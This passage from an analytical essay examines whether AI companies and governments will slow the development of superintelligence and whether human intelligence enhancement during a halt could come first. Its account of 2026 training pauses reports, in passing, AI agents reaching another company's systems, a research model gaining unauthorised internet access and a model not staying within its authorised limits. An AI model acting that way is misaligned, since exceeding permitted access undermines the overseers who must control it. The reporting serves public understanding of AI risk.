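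| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |

The two 64% results measure different opinions. The institute's figure combines people who would wait for proof of safety with people who would never build the machine. Few people will tell a pollster that they want something built before it is safe, and the institute was campaigning for a ban. The AP-NORC question does not cover what anyone should do about the pace, and people can dislike the pace for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. One participant, a truck driver, told reporters that he worried most about losing his job.

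News reports can also change the meaning of a poll's question. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) says that 70% of adults under 30 think the technology should be slowed, but the poll asked only whether it was developing too fast. A September 2026 poll that did distinguish slowing from stopping found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*). It is therefore well established that most Americans favor caution, but not that most want superintelligence never to be built.

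The public's priorities also differ from the government's. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, which is President Trump's main reason for not slowing down. But voters have no obvious party to support on this issue. Pointer reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

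### Pledges with conditions

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that it dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The change reflects Vinge's point about bans. It also means that the commitment to pause is weakest when a rival is close behind, which is when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

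In July, employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The companies soon adopted the word "pacing". Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) calls it the more anodyne term and says of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping".

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay proposing that companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*, and promised to match the commitment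 on evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI also agreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

Developers found it easier to agree in public than to settle the terms. In October, Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon find out how hard it is to get every leading developer to accept one. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought this could be harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear arms treaties. The promise about evaluators has also been difficult to carry out. The blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators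 in but have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

Both companies went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They proposed limiting how much more intelligent than people a machine may become, and letting developers raise the limits as safety methods improve.

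These statements are close to LeCun's version of the reluctance argument, and under them the builders decide what is safe. Zvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can build such a machine safely, or how Anthropic would find out if it could not.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to set thresholds that a company could pass only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, the main requirement would be that people can still monitor the model. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick the next word from ten equally likely ones, so a lower number is better. OpenAI calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own results. Companies can measure perplexity easily, but they would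 have to use the same text to compare results. Perplexity is also a poor guide to what an agent will do when left alone with a computer for several hours.

### What the companies paused

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, after its agents reached another company's systems in July. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and moved resources to safety. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and began to release GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting that run.

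Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own at the end of August. It had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Axios reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. This is more demanding than a pause of a fixed number of weeks, although Anthropic both wrote and applied the criteria.

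OpenAI paused again on 20 September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, repaired the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. METR and Redwood Research, which had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, said they had not verified its repairs.

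In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

Anthropic's latest delay, unlike the others, was not caused by an incident, according to the company. Amodei wrote in a November essay that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model gains its basic abilities. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour fits what its developers intend.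 *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to safety and security, that more than 100 others are following, and that smaller-scale research continues.

In the table below, "stopped" means a company gave something up for good, and "slowed" means the company delayed or suspended it. "Made conditional" covers promises that depend on rivals' actions, governments or the company's own judgement.

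| 2026 | Act | Kind | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Made conditional | A pause now requires a significant lead |
| July | Employees sign "Pacing the Frontier" | Carried on | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic stopped |
| Summer | Anthropic pauses some training for several weeks | Slowed | New models in September and November |
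| August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Slowed | GPT-6 Astra from 3 September |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for slower development | Made conditional | Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Slowed | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Stopped | GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
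| November | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google release new models | Carried on | Anthropic sells shares to the public |
| November | Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | Slowed | Due to end in January |
| 30 November | OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence | Made conditional | No common standard yet |

The companies on the list have stopped only one version of one product, and OpenAI soon had a newer version on sale. None of them has given up the goal of building more capable systems.

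### What the delays cost

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The delay would use up half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's nearest rival. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, Amodei also wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

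A company that postpones a training run can lose part of its lead without much delaying the arrival of dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay. In the median result, dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the postponed run should start from a better design.

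Anthropic also announced an experiment that may matter more. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. If a company finishes such a model every three months, a 14-day wait keeps the newest one out of that research about 15% of the time. Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. With a 90-day wait, each model would become available for that research at about the time the next one was finished, so the research would always use a model one version behind.

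Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and his model generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Still, his estimates support the idea that restricting what new models may be used for could slow progress more than postponing one training run.

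Outsiders cannot check most of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. The company had already mentioned the delay in the share-sale prospectus it filed on 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blog accepts that Anthropic postponed something. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule.

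The delay does not seem to have frightened investors. Anthropic's listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to UA.News. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's essay, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) asks whether calls for a slowdown are about safety or strategy. A company can have both motives, and what it gives up is better evidence of reluctance than its essays. The losses appear to be real, but small next to the sums the companies are raising.

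### What governments have required

Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

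A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on advanced AI. Amodei welcomed the channel. It could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it does not limit what either country builds.

The binding laws in California, New York and the European Union are modest, and none forbids building a superintelligence. California has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has required the makers of the largest models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. In July 2026 it postponed its separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. Companies can also treat the paperwork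 as a formality. Zvi complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept a different policy for its own decisions.

Congress has passed no comparable federal law. Pointer reported in October that members of both parties had proposed measures but that none was likely to advance before the midterm elections. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift and notes that calls for restrictions are growing. Amodei has asked for legislation that would let the government block dangerous training runs as well as releases. If Congress passed such a law, one company's restraint would no longer give its American competitors an advantage.

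Lifland thinks even this would not be enough, because making superintelligence safe would probably take many years of slower development and the American lead over China is much shorter. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears authoritarian states would build the machine first. Both accept that a country should not hold back indefinitely while a determined rival goes ahead, so they differ mainly over how long safety will take and whether China would agree to slow down.

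### Two readings of the record

On one reading, the reluctance argument has failed. The people closest to the technology say publicly that it could escape human control, and they are building it anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic resumed work within weeks of each summer and autumn pause, and released GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Zvi's *AI #195* lists a protest at Anthropic on the day its shares began trading and an attempt to sue AI companies to make them stop. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, but the company's work continued, as the Manhattan Project did after Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos.

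The other reading is that developers restrain themselves once harm is visible. The summer's incidents led two fierce competitors to stop valuable work without a law or treaty requiring it, and OpenAI withheld a finished model it could have sold. Anthropic then delayed a training run that it said had caused no harm. Opinion has also moved quickly. In early 2024 Aguirre called opposition to superhuman AI rare in the field, but by the end of 2026 the head of OpenAI was asking for limits on superintelligence.

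The first reading fits the record better if the question is whether fear alone will keep anyone from building the machine. The pauses show that companies will accept delays to repair their security, as one would expect of any business with a faulty product, but premise 2 of the reluctance argument is true only if they would give up the product. However, nobody has yet tested that premise on superintelligence, because no developer is known to have been in a position to build one. Someone could work on today's models in good conscience and still refuse to take the last step to superintelligence, if she could recognise it.

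If a company kept up a long pause while a rival overtook it, that would be strong evidence for the second reading. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's September pause, and OpenAI still waited another nine days, but 11 days is too short to be much evidence. The delay in Anthropic's pretraining is a better test. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Amodei says he will postpone the run again if security is not good enough by January. An extension of several months, with outside evaluators confirming that the work had stopped, would be hard to explain as public relations. If training began on schedule with the security goals unmet, or soon after a rival pulled ahead, that would support the first reading.

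It would also help to see how a company responds to a danger it cannot fix. So far the pauses have mostly dealt with problems that engineers could work on directly, such as faulty software, weak isolation and poor monitoring. Amodei's promise to stop and OpenAI's preference for never building superintelligence apply to the harder case of a model that remains dangerous after every attempt to fix it. A developer that then abandoned that line of research instead of moving on to the next version would be doing what the reluctance argument predicts, but everyone else able to build the machine would have to do the same.

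## Enhancing people first while machines are held back

If every capable developer held back for long enough, the slower routes to superintelligence would have time to catch up. No strongly enhanced child could turn 20 before 2047, so enhanced humans can get there first only if something delays the machines. Reluctance to build them might do that, and so might a technical stall. A war or an economic collapse might too, but it would probably also close the genetics laboratories.

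People could refuse to build a superintelligent machine even if they never enhanced anyone. But anyone who predicts that enhanced people will reach superintelligence first also has to predict a long delay to AI. Reluctance to build the machines could cause that delay only if it stopped AI companies for a generation without stopping human enhancement.

### What the proposals recommend

Bostrom made the mildest proposal, under the heading "Competent humans first, please" in a 2014 article that Live Science reprinted as *5 Ways the Superintelligence Revolution Might Happen*. He suggested genetic engineering and new institutions that would make people collectively wiser. He did not ask anyone to stop AI research, even though he expected enhancement to make the machines arrive sooner.

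Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt the development of superintelligent machines first. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online supplement, they argue that the alignment problem is solvable but beyond today's researchers, who can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right. They compare these researchers to the alchemists, who kept fooling themselves about turning lead into gold. They also argue that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would already be dangerous, and that nobody could check its answer. They think people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice their own mistakes in time.

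Those people would still need years or decades to do the work. Yudkowsky and Soares write that enhancement is "not a plan for how not to die in 2028 or 2032". They call its feasibility very uncertain but recommend it as the most promising of several things to try after a halt.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty for the halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Any computing cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, would have to move to an inspected facility. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), companies had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵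 calculations by 2025, so the ban would cover work that is now routine.

The halt could last for decades. The suggested conditions for ending it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and broad agreement that the methods work. None of the conditions requires enhanced people. MIRI does not expect governments to sign soon. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), calls a global halt "not currently politically tractable".

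Benson-Tilsen puts more weight on enhancement in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (November 2025). HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, by which he mainly means changing people themselves, whereas Vinge meant giving them better tools. He had written earlier, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, that delaying AGI "only helps if you have an out", and he sees enhancement as a use for the time a halt would provide.

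All three proposals end with a machine being built. Bostrom called enhancement an indirect path to machine superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares want enhanced researchers to design a safe one, and Benson-Tilsen wants people who can manage the arrival of AGI. Complete success would therefore put more capable people in charge of building the machine, but it would not mean that enhanced humans had reached superintelligence first.

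The proposals also recommend that human enhancement come first, but they don't predict that it will. Bostrom wrote in the same article that he had no strong opinion about when human-level machines would arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares call for a halt because they expect AI to reach superintelligence first without one. Benson-Tilsen assumes a substantial chance that AGI will arrive within ten years and a substantial chance that it will take many decades.

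### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen offers a "three-line proof" that enhancement would reduce the risk from AGI, though he adds that it isn't really a proof. It uses the reversal test, which Bostrom introduced in a paper on enhancement:

1. Would making many people less intelligent reduce the risk? No.
2. Is the present level of intelligence likely to be the best one for avoiding it? No.
3. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

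The test is useful against people who prefer the present level only because they are used to it. But the first answer is open to doubt, because AI progress may depend on a limited supply of brilliant engineers. If so, having fewer of them would slow it, and a slightly less intelligent species might never build AGI.

Benson-Tilsen himself replies to the second line of argument in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where he lists every reason he can think of that enhancement might do harm. Laws, professional norms and ways of persuading people have adapted to humans as they are. A sudden change could disrupt whatever ability society now has to control dangerous technology, so the present level of intelligence may be better than chance would suggest. The test also shows only which direction to move in, and a small step in that direction is much easier to defend than his goal of 7 SD.

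He has other arguments that do not depend on the test. One is that society would have less reason to risk building AGI if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases. That might weaken the public case for AGI, but companies would still want workers they can copy. He also argues that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones do, just as operating on a patient takes more knowledge than injuring one. If so, extra intelligence should help the people trying to make AI safe more than it helps those who would build it carelessly.

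Finally, he expects smarter research leaders to see the danger and stop. Some might, but many of today's very able researchers already put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more and continue their work.

### Whether enhancement would bring AI sooner

Bostrom concedes that enhancement would speed up AI research, and Benson-Tilsen explains how in his second article. Large training runs depend on money and chips, he argues, while basic research depends on difficult new ideas, so enhancement would speed up basic research more. Basic research is also harder to regulate, because a few people can do it with ordinary computers and inspectors can't spot it from outside.

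Safety research depends on ideas too, but it may gain less. Researchers trying to make AI more capable can run many experiments, quickly see which ones worked and combine their results with other people's. Alignment researchers have fewer useful experiments, because many of the problems they worry about would appear only in systems that nobody has built. Benson-Tilsen suggests that alignment benefits mainly from additional extremely intelligent people, whereas AI development also benefits from additional fairly intelligent ones. Early, weak enhancement would produce fairly intelligent people. This reasoning conflicts with his surgeon argument, and nobody has evidence to settle which effect is larger. *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project* lists cognitive enhancement among the areas "where the sign is unclear", meaning that faster progress might do good or harm.

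A halt partly addresses the objection, since enhanced engineers could not legally train a dangerous system. But it works better against large training runs than against ideas. Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research, which they think is practical partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but successful enhancement would increase that number.

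Emulating brains first would still leave a later transition to AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, that transition should be less explosive, because the emulations would already be numerous and fast. But society would have gone through two dangerous transitions instead of one, and the effect on the total risk is unclear.

### Values, consent and access

Enhanced people might be more capable without being wiser. Benson-Tilsen compares them to a three-year-old who suddenly has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. People who choose enhancement early, for themselves or their children, may also be unusually willing to ignore warnings. If they formed a close community, they could all make the same mistakes and persuade everyone else to trust them.

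Yudkowsky and Soares reply that modestly enhanced people would have essentially the same brain structure and emotions as everyone else, while an AI might have motives nobody understands. They would start with people who are visibly altruistic, raise their intelligence slowly and give them well-designed institutions to work in. They admit that a power grab is a reasonable worry. Their reply is most convincing for small changes, and it doesn't extend to emulations. Benson-Tilsen thinks the risk of distorted values is much higher with emulations, because the parts of the brain most involved in values vary more in structure and would be harder to model accurately.

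The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson also worry about raising intelligence without improving morals. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* responds that Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002, while the average number of international conflicts under way fell from six a year in the 1950s to less than one in the early 2000s. This shows that higher scores need not lead to more violence. But trade, nuclear weapons and many other things changed in the same period, and a gradual rise across a whole country is weak evidence of how a small group far more intelligent than everyone else would behave.

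A more practical objection, from a commenter on Benson-Tilsen's second article, is that millions of people already have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on the risk from AI. Perhaps intelligence does little to improve people's judgement about which problems matter, or perhaps most people, however clever, follow money and interest.

Consent is a related problem, because an embryo can't agree to be enhanced the way an adult can agree to a brain implant. Benson-Tilsen points out that parents could also select for health and sanity, which would benefit the child. But the plan also needs many of these children to spend their careers on alignment, and they may prefer to be musicians or to work for an AI company. A government that forced them to do the work would confirm its critics' fears. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* makes the charge of eugenics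 in its title. Eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children, led to forced sterilisation in the twentieth century.

Benson-Tilsen would address inequality by making enhancement available to everyone. He thinks restricting it to trustworthy people would be unworkable and wrong, and that wide access would help the majority control reckless minorities. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a "crack team" of genetically engineered geniuses, which would be easier to supervise but would concentrate power. Wide access would also give more people the ability to advance AI, so a plan that did more for equality would make the halt harder to maintain. Any new method would probably be expensive at first, so the first enhanced generation could be unequal even if later ones were not.

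Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who oppose enhancement can still support a halt now and argue about enhancement afterwards.

### How long the halt would have to last

A simple calculation shows how much the plan asks of a halt. Suppose enhanced adults are *n* years away and the halt has the same chance, *f*, of failing in each year. The chance that it lasts long enough is:

P = (1 − f)ⁿ

If *n* is 25 years, P is 60% when *f* is 2%, 28% when *f* is 5% and 7% when *f* is 10%. At those rates, a halt would last 50, 20 or 10 years on average. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the chance that a halt on superintelligence would fail.

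Twenty-five years would be about right only if a safe and powerful method already existed. A commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification*, a forum post from March 2026, notes that a child enhanced now would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. In the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's second article, one participant thought $200 million to $1 billion might produce a strong genetic method in five or ten years, after which the children would still have to grow up. Another guessed about 50 years in all, because doctors would want to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood before modifying another more heavily.

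A ten-year wait would require a method that works on adults. Besides gene editing and implants, Benson-Tilsen mentions drugs that might give adults back a child's ability to learn, and surgery to add more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons. He has not looked into the drugs enough to know whether the idea makes sense, and scientists don't yet know how to grow good enough neurons.

Slower AI development would give people more time for enhancement. If builders needed another ten years to reach superintelligence after the halt collapsed, the halt would have to last only 15 years. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world had dismantled its AI chips and chip factories, but their draft leaves existing chips in place. AI might also stall for technical reasons, whatever governments do. The table shows the chance that enhanced adults arrive in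 time under each assumption.

| Assumption | f = 2% | f = 5% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced adults in 25 years | 60% | 28% | 7% |
| In 10 years, by a method for adults | 82% | 60% | 35% |
| In 40 years | 45% | 13% | 1% |
| In 25 years, and builders need 10 more years after the halt fails | 74% | 46% | 21% |
| In 25 years, with a 20% chance that AI stalls that long anyway | 68% | 42% | 26% |

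The possibility of a stall matters most when the halt is weak. If the chance of a long stall is 20%, the result is at least 20%, even if the halt fails at once.

The result depends almost entirely on *f* multiplied by *n*. A 5% yearly risk for ten years gives the same 60% as a 2% risk for 25 years, because both products are 0.5. A product of 0.7 gives about an even chance, and a product of 2 gives about 13%. Halving the wait therefore helps about as much as halving the yearly risk. In practice *f* matters more, because it is far less certain. The wait is probably between 10 and 50 years, whereas the yearly risk could plausibly be below 1% or above 20%. The yearly risk has to be below 2.7% for an even chance of lasting 25 years.

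The value could be worryingly high. Twenty-five years is more than 200 times as long as Anthropic's six-week delay. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. Their treaty allows a country to withdraw with 12 months' notice and requires a review every three years, which makes eight reviews in 25 years. If each review had a one in ten chance of ending the halt, the halt would have a 43% chance of surviving all eight, even with no secret projects.

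The yearly risk may also change. The computation needed to train an AI to a given level has been falling threefold each year. If that continued, a job that needs 16 H100s would need fewer than six after one year and less than one after three, and an ordinary computer could do it after about five. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research mainly for this reason. They warn that a single advance can reduce the computation needed as much as two average years of progress, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did. If *f* started at 2% and rose by half a percentage point a year, the chance of lasting 25 years would be 12% instead of 60%. But the risk could also fall, because inspectors might improve and countries might come to trust the treaty. If *f* started at 10% and halved every five years, the chance would be 37% instead of 7%.

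Enhancement itself could raise *f* near the end, when the first enhanced adults began to have ideas about AI. The halt would also need to last while they worked, and ten more years would lower the three original results to 49%, 17% and 3%.

A halt could help even if it ended before any enhanced adults were ready. Scher and colleagues think a pause of just five years might reduce the risk substantially, because unenhanced researchers would have more time to work on safety.

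All these results assume that a halt begins and that enhancement works. To find how long the halt must last under other assumptions, a reader can add the years needed to develop a method, raise the children and finish their work, then subtract the years that builders would need after the halt failed. For example, 8 + 22 + 10 − 5 gives 35 years. If the halt has a 3% chance of failing each year, it lasts that long 34% of the time. If there is also a 20% chance that governments agree to it soon and a 50% chance that enhancement produces people who are able and willing to do the work, the whole plan succeeds about 3% of the time. Raising those last two chances to 80% and 90% raises the plan's chance of success to about 25%.
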